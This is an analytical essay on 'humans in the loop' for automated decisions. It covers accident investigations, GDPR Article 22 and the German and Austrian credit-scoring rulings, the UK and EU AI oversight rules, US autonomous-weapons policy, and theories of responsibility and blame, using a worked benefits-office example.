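Investigators can show in detail how decisions combined in one accident, but not how often the same arrangement fails, because they usually study it only after a failure. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each trip carried the same small risk, one death in 50,000 trips would give a 95% confidence interval from about one death in two million trips to one in 9,000. Even that range is misleading, since the route is being studied only because somebody died there. Finding out whether the second operator made a difference would require comparing crashes and near misses on trips with one operator and trips with two. The 18 operators whom managers caught using phones can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, because managers mostly checked people whom someone had already reported.

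Safe outcomes can also be misleading. The Zurich control centre had left one controller on duty at night for years, and managers who judged the practice by its results would have had little reason to change it before the collision.

Hindsight bias also leads people who know how an event ended to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. In Tempe, a police officer who drove towards the crash site at 5 mph could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, but he was taking part in a test of how far away the pedestrian could be seen. The engineers' fear of needless braking may also have seemed more reasonable before the crash than it does now. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions, but it suggests that the engineers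 had a real risk to weigh. An investigation into a failure to brake can identify the harm done by the pause before braking, but not the collisions it may have prevented. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

The analyst's note about Minab looks decisive for the same reason. Judging whether staff should have found and acted on it requires knowing how many similar notes analysts had recorded and how many of those concerned sites that were still military.

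Reconstructing what each person knew at each moment can reduce the effect of hindsight. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, built a timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. When the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) had not yet issued either crew an instruction to climb or descend. The controller's instruction came late, but nothing he could see made descending a worse choice than climbing. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Boeing crew to descend too.

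## Which human decision the law looks at

Lawmakers have to specify in advance which decisions a rule covers, whereas accident investigators can trace every decision that led to an outcome. Laws usually cover one or two points in a process, so an organisation can comply at those points while the mistakes that hurt people happen somewhere else.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit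 consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A human can therefore matter under Article 22 either by making the decision or by reviewing it afterwards. If a clerk at the bank genuinely decides each application, the article does not cover the refusals. If the software refuses applicants by itself under one of the exceptions, the bank needs someone like the appeals officer. A refusal that the software issues alone is still solely automated, however carefully the annotator and the manager who set the cut-off did their work.

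This gives the bank a reason to add a clerk, because her involvement removes both the prohibition and the extra duty to explain the logic of the decision. European data-protection authorities foresaw that organisations might add a reviewer only for show. In guidelines revised in 2018, their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, required that the review be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

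### A score as a decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

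The Court considered each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. As for the effect on the applicant, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision when it produces the score.

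The Court thus applied the word "solely" to the score, not the refusal. No human took part in calculating the score, so an employee at the lender could not make that step less automated. Her work matters only as evidence of how much the lender relies on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision at all, and that on this question the Court depended on the referring court's description of what lenders do.

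Its main reason was that counting only the refusal would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it would have made no decision. The lender could not explain the score, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

Suppose an agency sends a bank low scores for 200 applicants. The invented figures below show how the bank's practice could change the legal position of both organisations.

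| What the bank does | Applicants refused | The agency's score | The bank's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its software refuses everyone with a low score | 200 | An automated decision | An automated decision |
| A clerk signs each refusal and rarely departs from the score | 196 | Probably an automated decision | Depends on whether her review is more than a token |
| A clerk weighs income, savings and debts, and the score is one factor | 120 | Probably not a decision | A human decision |

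The agency does the same thing in every row, but whether it has made a decision depends on how another company uses the score, which the agency may not be able to see. If it sends one woman's score to two banks on the same day, it could be making a decision about her in the first bank's case but not in the second's.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how strongly a bank relies on a score. People with low scores often have low incomes or large debts too, so a careful clerk might have refused most of the 196 without seeing the score. The bank could test this by having the clerk decide a sample of applications before seeing their scores.

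### Two organisations after SCHUFA

In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The consumer complained about both companies, and the data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found no human involvement in the rejection.

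According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority held that each company had made an automated decision. The exception for contracts permitted the supplier's decision, even though it depended on KSV1870's decision, which was unlawful because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no authorisation in law and no consent. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores from this consumer's data for automated decisions without the consumer's consent. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since restated the SCHUFA test in another case. Under that test, a score counts as a decision if it largely guides what the third party does and so affects the person considerably.

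German courts disagreed about how to prove that a company relies on a credit score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the higher court in Nuremberg decided that a mere possibility of influence was not enough. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, part of the higher courts' reasoning was that German consumer credit rules require lenders to consider income and other factors. Courts should therefore not assume that the score determines the lender's decision.

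On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice took a position between the two. As *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) reports, an applicant must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable contract decision at about the same time. The courts then presume that the decision depended heavily on the score, which SCHUFA can try to rebut. The Federal Court sent all four cases back to the court in Dresden, which had not established how the scores affected particular contracts.

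The presumption helps applicants, who cannot see how a bank decides. It rests on fairly weak evidence, because a refusal soon after a low score may have other causes. But SCHUFA can ask its clients how they decide, and an applicant usually can't, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on SCHUFA.

Beata Hubrig, a Berlin lawyer, objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that people can now learn how SCHUFA weights its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb made a similar criticism in comments to the Berliner Morgenpost. Because the right to this information is tied to a decision, someone who wants to correct a misleading score before applying for a loan has no refusal to cite.

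When the right does apply, the explanation must describe the procedure actually used in terms the person can understand, and the CJEU ruled in 2025 that a formula is not enough. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an agency could show how different data would have changed the result. According to inSüdthüringen's *Bundesgerichtshof*, a new German law on scoring, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, will also require agencies to disclose on request the scores they calculated in the previous twelve months and the criteria that influenced them most.

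The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the amendment would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to drop the change.

PayTechLaw recommends that banks document how much weight the score carried. If a bank wants to avoid giving the score a determining role, PayTechLaw also recommends showing that the bank made an overall assessment, which may include a record of human involvement. Such a record would show that a clerk opened the file, but not that she would have decided differently if the file had warranted it.

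### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses this problem directly. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it let ministers make regulations on which cases count.

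Which human decision counts matters less in Britain than in the EU, because British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and allow them to respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act therefore moves much of the protection from the original decision to the review of complaints, and applicants who don't complain don't get that review.

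The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

In the invented benefits office, a caseworker and a supervisor who both approve suspensions without reading the files would probably fail this test, while a single caseworker who reads each file properly might pass. The number of reviewers is not part of the test, which makes it harder for an organisation to comply by adding signatures.

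It's less clear how the British test applies when the process involves both a credit agency and a lender. If a court examines only the lender's refusal, a clerk's careful review counts as meaningful human involvement. If the court follows SCHUFA, it must also ask whether the credit agency had already made a decision without human involvement. British courts may take that 2023 judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

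### What makes a reviewer effective

A regulator also needs a way to tell careful clerks from careless ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, addresses this problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper offers no legal interpretation but adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the system's output, the agency to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is actually trying to prevent harm.

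Poland's public employment service shows how someone can have formal authority but lack agency. From 2014 to 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined what help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many cases, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A rule based only on whether advisers had the power to override the algorithm would not have accounted for these obstacles.

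Intentions are harder to regulate. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same company, with the same targets, might well do the same.

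The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it decided alone whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but it applies inside a single organisation. It also requires the organisation to show that its reviewers make a difference. High agreement between staff and the system is a reason to look more closely. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's assessment in 95% of cases. This figure does not show how many of those assessments officers should have changed.

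### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the people who build a system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include assessing whether someone is creditworthy or eligible for public benefits, so the article would cover both the bank's software and a benefits office's eligibility system.

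As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware that she may rely on it too much (the article names automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

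Article 14 mostly lists things the overseer must be able to do, so a provider can comply even if the overseer never overrides anything. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a benefits office gave its caseworker 17 minutes for a file that needed 30, the software might satisfy Article 14 while the office failed to provide enough support under Article 26. Neither article sets a minimum review time or an acceptable error rate, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether the office had complied.

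### When two people must confirm

The AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems compare faces or other bodily features with a database to identify people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

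For example, when a camera system matches a passer-by with a person on a watch list, the organisation may act on the match only if two trained employees both confirm it. This rule creates what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, and it protects people from false matches. It does not address matches that the system misses, or require a second person to check who put the name on the list or how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

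The introduction to the Act (recital 73) allows one of the two people who verify a result to be the person who operates the system, and the two may belong to different organisations. The verification need not cause unnecessary delay, and it may be enough for the system to record the two checks automatically. The Act also requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result. An investigator could therefore tell who confirmed a match, but not whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer. Whether the checks are independent depends on whether "separately" means that the two people work without seeing each other's answers, or only that each of them presses a button.

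The EDPS calls this kind of double check the "four-eyes principle" and accepts both versions. The word "separately" would fit better if neither person knew the other's answer, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph could still make the same mistake.

EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception is broad, since these are probably the most common reasons to identify people in this way. They are also the ones where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

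Even where it applies, police who identify people live in public places need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, except in urgent cases, when they must request authorisation within 24 hours. The Act also prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. The police may therefore be able to act after one officer, rather than two, has confirmed a match, in an operation that a judge approved without seeing any individual match.

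Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Representatives of the member states confirmed an agreement to amend the AI Act in May 2026, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reported, and the changes took effect in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as machinery or medical devices. The December 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, benefits and remote biometric identification, and therefore to the two-person rule.

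### Judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was issued in 2012 and replaced by a revised version in January 2023. The revised version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a number of people or a particular approval.

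The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows the department to develop and use such weapons. The relevant judgment could be a commander's decision to activate a weapon in a certain area for a certain time. In a 2018 paper for a UN group of experts, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

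The directive also creates decision points long before anyone fires. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Certain defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

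Merel Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the debate focuses too much on the person who operates the weapon. In a planned air strike, staff have usually studied the target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the weapon before a pilot takes off. The pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates that others have prepared, without being able to see or assess the target. If human control meant that the last operator had to select and judge the target, many ordinary strikes would fail the test even though they involve no autonomous weapon. Ekelhof therefore regards control as distributed across the targeting process.

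The strike on the school in Minab supports the argument, if the anonymous officials' account is right. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so a review of autonomous weapons would not have addressed the outdated database entry. The planning software, Maven, is not a weapon and appears to fall outside the review too. The analyst noticed that the site had changed years before the launch, and no rule about the launch crew would have brought the note to the people selecting targets.

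But if control is distributed across a process, a military could easily claim that the process as a whole contains enough of it. It could point to analysts, lawyers and commanders even if they all relied on one old record that none of them had checked. Ekelhof's description would be more useful as a basis for specific duties at earlier steps. For example, a rule could require a review by the team for preventing civilian harm, or a recent image of the site, before a commander may approve a target.

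### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) objects to relying on human reviewers in the first place. He surveyed 41 policies from different jurisdictions. Some restricted decisions made without humans, some emphasised that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm, and some required human input to be meaningful.

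Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and to recognise when it is wrong. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official, which shields both the agency and the supplier from scrutiny.

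Green proposes moving oversight from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. Green therefore sees the choice to adopt the system as the most important decision point, and Article 22 does not cover it.

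The child-protection studies in Allegheny County and another American county suggest that people can work well with an imperfect algorithm, which could be read as a sign that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. However, both studies measured what happened when people used the tool, and Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

Johann Laux (2023), whose proposal the EDPS describes, would keep human overseers but build the institution on distrust of them. Organisations would have to justify a system's use in detail and publish tests of how well oversight works. Overseers would serve limited terms, several people would take part in decisions, and those affected could go to court. Laux accepts that this could not guarantee a risk-free system. The EDPS adds that the arrangement may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, since every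 new overseer would learn them.

The EDPS accepts much of Green's objection. It warns that relying on human operators as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. But it keeps individual oversight as an additional measure. This seems right, because an institution approving a system cannot know that somebody will later enter a claimant's income incorrectly. A caseworker can notice that error if she has enough time and information.

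## Who is responsible, and whether the plural helps

If nobody notices a wrongly entered income, an honest claimant may lose her benefit, and she will want to know who is responsible. In a process with several decision points, that question has at least four meanings, and the answer can be a different person for each.

In the invented benefits office, the manager who lowered the threshold, the caseworker and the supervisor could each have prevented one honest claimant's suspension. All three are causally responsible because each made a difference to the outcome. Blame depends on whether someone should have acted differently, given what she knew and could do. The caseworker may deserve little blame if nobody could have read the file properly in the seventeen minutes she had.

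Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to somebody who can object or impose consequences. It may fall on the head of the office, who never saw the file but answers for what her staff do. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for the loss, and would normally fall on the office itself. An inquiry could therefore give four different answers without contradicting itself.

### Many hands

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible, because she may have had no way of knowing what was happening. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that treats an official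 who objected like one who pressed ahead.

Thompson preferred to judge officials individually. He asked whether a person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He did not accept that an official escapes responsibility because somebody else would have done the same in her place.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to software, which is usually the work of many people. She described three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Her remedies included clear standards of care and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Strict liability would compensate the claimant, but it wouldn't identify which employee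 should have acted differently.

The problem of many hands is partly one of evidence, and better records help with that part, although Chiodo and colleagues argue that a long series of exchanges between a person and a program can be hard to interpret even with a full log. But even a perfect log of the office's work could show that everyone behaved reasonably. The manager had orders to catch more fraud, the caseworker did what she could in the time she had, and the supervisor relied on a colleague with a good record. Each has a decent excuse, yet the office predictably suspended nearly 300 honest people.

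Thompson returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) and proposed making people responsible in advance for the design of an organisation. In this case, whoever combined a lower threshold with unchanged staff hours would have to answer for the combination. That seems right, but it works only if someone had been assigned to check the combination.

### When one person takes the blame

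The opposite can also happen, when many people contribute to a failure and one takes the blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues distinguish this from a "liability sponge", a term from earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang. Both absorb liability, but only the crumple zone does so to protect something else, such as the reputation of a technology or the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

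Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. They say that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology has faced any known consequences, and that the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version.

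Elish described the crumple zone as the "nearest human operator", but the captain faced the homicide charge, and neither helmsman did. In an organisation with several decision points, blame can fall on someone above the person at the controls but below the people who chose the system. Requiring a second signature in the benefits office might therefore only let the office choose whom to blame.

The concept of a moral crumple zone has limits as a defence. The operator in Tempe could have braked and was watching a television show, and Uber's failures don't excuse hers. A person may have been able to prevent a harm even if blaming her protects others who could also have prevented it, and both are probably true of Tempe. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Most of the evidence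 for moral crumple zones comes from cases that writers chose because the blame looked lopsided, so it doesn't show how common these zones are.

### Tracing an outcome to somebody

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions meant to guarantee in advance that somebody will be responsible. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped to design or operate the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

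The idea of tracing comes from philosophical work on cases such as drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is still responsible because he could control himself when he started drinking.

The benefits office might well fail the tracing condition. Suppose the data scientist knows that the score predicts what investigators find suspicious, but not how little time the caseworker has. The manager knows about the time pressure but thinks the score predicts proven fraud. The caseworker knows her files but has never seen how many of the people she passes on are honest. Together they know enough to foresee wrongful suspensions, but none of them does alone. The condition is useful here because it suggests a remedy. If the data scientist explains the score to the manager before the threshold changes, the manager can foresee the harm and is accountable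 for it.

Manuel Vargas objects in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not reasonably have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to. A data scientist who picked the target five years ago could not have known which threshold a future manager would choose. A defender of tracing can reply that she only had to foresee the general kind of harm. But the more general the harm, the more people could have foreseen it, which brings back the problem of many hands.

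The words "at least one" create another problem. The office could send one employee on a course about the software and name her as the person who understands it. If she has no power to change the threshold or the staffing, the training only makes her easier to blame.

### A score for each contribution

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to calculate how much an outcome depended on each person. They begin with elections. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, yet the votes together caused it. Five voters would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive.

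They define a person's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's choice alone. A voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, while each winning voter in a 6–5 election scores 1 because k is already 0. A choice that was not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

Now suppose the caseworker and the supervisor both approve suspending the honest claimant, and the office's computer acts on all the day's approvals overnight.

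If both approvals were required, either person could have prevented the suspension by refusing. Nothing else would have had to change, so k = 0 and each person has a responsibility score of 1.

If either approval was enough, one refusal would have made no difference. The caseworker's choice becomes decisive only if the supervisor refuses. That is one change, so k = 1 and the caseworker scores 1/2. The supervisor also scores 1/2, by the same reasoning.

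The phrase "two humans in the loop" describes both offices equally well. The table adds variations, including the panel in which two of three votes suspend a claim.

| Rule | What happened | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Both approved | 1 each |
| Either can approve | Both approved, with effect at the same time | 1/2 each |
| Either can approve | The caseworker's approval took effect first | Caseworker 1 or 1/2, supervisor 0 |
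| Two of three must approve | All three approved | 1/2 each |
| Two of three must approve | Two approved and one refused | 1 for each who approved, 0 for the other |

The third row has the same structure as Chockler and Halpern's example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, but he scores 0 because his rock hit nothing. The supervisor's approval likewise had no effect, because the payment had already stopped.

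The caseworker's score depends on whether it is acceptable to assume that the supervisor's approval would still have no effect if the caseworker refused. Under that assumption, refusing would save the claimant, so the caseworker scores 1. In fact, the supervisor's approval would then have stopped the payment. If that makes the assumption too unrealistic, the caseworker scores 1/2.

These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. When both approvals were required, they total 2. Including the manager, who could have saved the claimant by leaving the threshold alone, adds another 1, for a total of 3. The software's flag also scores 1, although nobody would blame it.

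The manager gets a score only if the analyst includes her in the model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) writes that a model with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. He considers it an advantage that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about which model fits the world, because that is usually the real dispute. Someone therefore has to decide whether the manager belongs in an inquiry before applying the formula, which cannot settle that question.

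### Why the score is not yet blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as a person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman whose shot kills the prisoner has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

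The supervisor in the benefits office may have signed without reading. After the threshold fell, the caseworker, working in haste, passed on 438 files, of which 294 concerned honest people. If the supervisor knew only those figures, she should have put the chance that this suspension was wrongful at 294/438, or about 67%. With both approvals required, her degree of blame is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67. If she sincerely believed that nine referrals in ten were correct, her degree of blame is 0.1. If the file contained a payslip that proved the claimant honest, one could instead judge her by what she would have known after reading the file, and her degree of blame would be close to 1.

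Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories consider what a person actually believed, what she should have believed, and what she believed afterwards, but they don't choose between these standards. Most of the argument about the supervisor's blame would be about which standard to use, and the arithmetic is easy once that is settled.

The results can also be strange. If the office had let either person suspend a claim alone, and the supervisor had signed the same unread file with the same knowledge, her degree of blame would have fallen from 0.67 to about 0.34. That is about half as much blame, even though she would have been just as careless and her office would have protected claimants less well.

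Chockler and Halpern acknowledge such limits. Their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral judgement, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for the score. They also propose weighting contributions, so that somebody who dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 scores more than somebody who adds 100. They say that each person scores 1/2 without the weights, but this seems to be a mistake. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both people score 1, with or without weights. The weights would not help the benefits office either when it requires both approvals, because each person's refusal would have changed the outcome.

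### The case for the plural

The singular phrase encourages people to look for one safeguard and stop when they find it. If the benefits office had announced that "a human in the loop" approves each suspension, a reader would have thought of the supervisor and overlooked the manager, whose decision affected hundreds of claims at once.

The phrase "humans in the loop" at least prompts the reader to ask which humans. Once the office has listed them, it can give each a duty that suits their decision. It could require the manager to test a new threshold on last year's claims before using it, the data scientist to check a sample of recorded frauds before training on them, and the supervisor to form an opinion before reading the caseworker's. An office that considered only the final approval would probably just ask the supervisor to be more careful.

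Crootof and colleagues make this case more broadly, writing that it is "humans all the way down". Listing the decision points keeps the plural "humans in the loop" from meaning everyone involved with the system.

### The case against it

The plural "humans in the loop" doesn't specify the order in which people decide, who can veto what, what each person knows, or who has authority over whom. It covers both an office where two people must approve a suspension and one where either can approve it alone, although the second wrongly suspends far more people. It also covers two people who rely on the same misleading file and a supervisor who is afraid to contradict her manager.

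Having several humans in the loop may also spread blame until nobody is held responsible. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, how far it spreads depends on the approval rule. If any one of ten officials could have suspended the claimant and all ten approved, each has a responsibility of 1/10. If all ten had to approve, each has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have prevented the suspension. An organisation that wants to protect its staff from criticism could therefore add officials who can each approve a suspension alone, which would also leave claimants less protected.

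People may feel less responsible even when the rule makes each of them decisive. In the Berlin experiments, partners checked less than people working alone when only their joint result counted, but just as much when they expected individual feedback. This evidence is indirect, since the experiments measured effort and not whether anyone would answer for a mistake. But it suggests that an organisation can add a second person without reducing the first person's effort if it keeps monitoring each person's work.

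American tort law has a principle that keeps blame from being spread too thinly. As Chockler and Halpern describe it, a defendant is no less responsible because someone else also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy together break a bottle worth $100 and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. The principle lets the owner be compensated, but it doesn't settle whether Suzy deserved to pay Billy's share.

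The plural is therefore a useful reminder to list the people who make decisions, but it doesn't describe well how their decisions fit together. Several other descriptions are more informative, each in a different way.

### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues think that anyone who requires a human in the loop should state what the human is for. They identify nine roles, which the table applies to the benefits office.

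| Role | Purpose | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, bias or results that don't fit the circumstances | The caseworker clears a claimant whose income somebody entered wrongly |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | The supervisor halts all suspensions after a database fault |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | The caseworker explains a suspension to the claimant |
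| Dignitary | To treat the person affected with respect | The appeals officer hears the claimant's own account |
| Accountability | To have somebody who answers for the decision | The supervisor puts her name on the suspension |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | A colleague adds a signature that nobody expects to matter |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Every suspension waits a day for approval |
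| Warm body | To preserve a job | The office keeps a screener whom it no longer needs |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A clerk enters a claimant's answers and tells her the result |

Distinguishing the roles is useful mainly because each requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but not to change them. A liability sponge only has to be present. If the benefits office says the supervisor is there to correct errors, she can reasonably ask for the whole file and half an hour to read it, but she needs neither if she is there only to slow the process down.

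One person can have several roles, and organisations may have reasons to disguise some of them. Crootof and colleagues point out that people often defend jobs by arguing that a human must catch the machine's mistakes. They also doubt that designers would admit to wanting a liability sponge. They suggest that regulators could apply lighter scrutiny when the description of roles is well defended, and respond to evasive descriptions with fines or a presumption of bad faith. Even an honest list of roles would leave out the approval rule, because the caseworker and the supervisor could both be correcting errors whether the office needs one approval or two.

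Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud, as evidence of what a human in a corrective role can do. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply, all without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The difference in error rates is large, but the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, and a 44% error rate is still poor. The figures also don't show whether stating the reviewers' role would have improved their work.

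### Society in the loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gives a human in the loop two functions. She can notice and correct misbehaviour, and she can be an "accountable entity" who bears the consequences if the system causes harm and so has a reason to prevent it. The second function comes close to making her a moral crumple zone unless she also has the power to prevent the harm. Rahwan also allows for people in slower loops, such as the programmers who develop an autonomous vehicle over several years.

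He mainly argues that oversight by an individual works when everyone agrees on the goal, as passengers do about landing safely. When a system affects people with competing interests, society also has to agree on how to trade off values, who benefits and who is left worse off. He sums this up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract.

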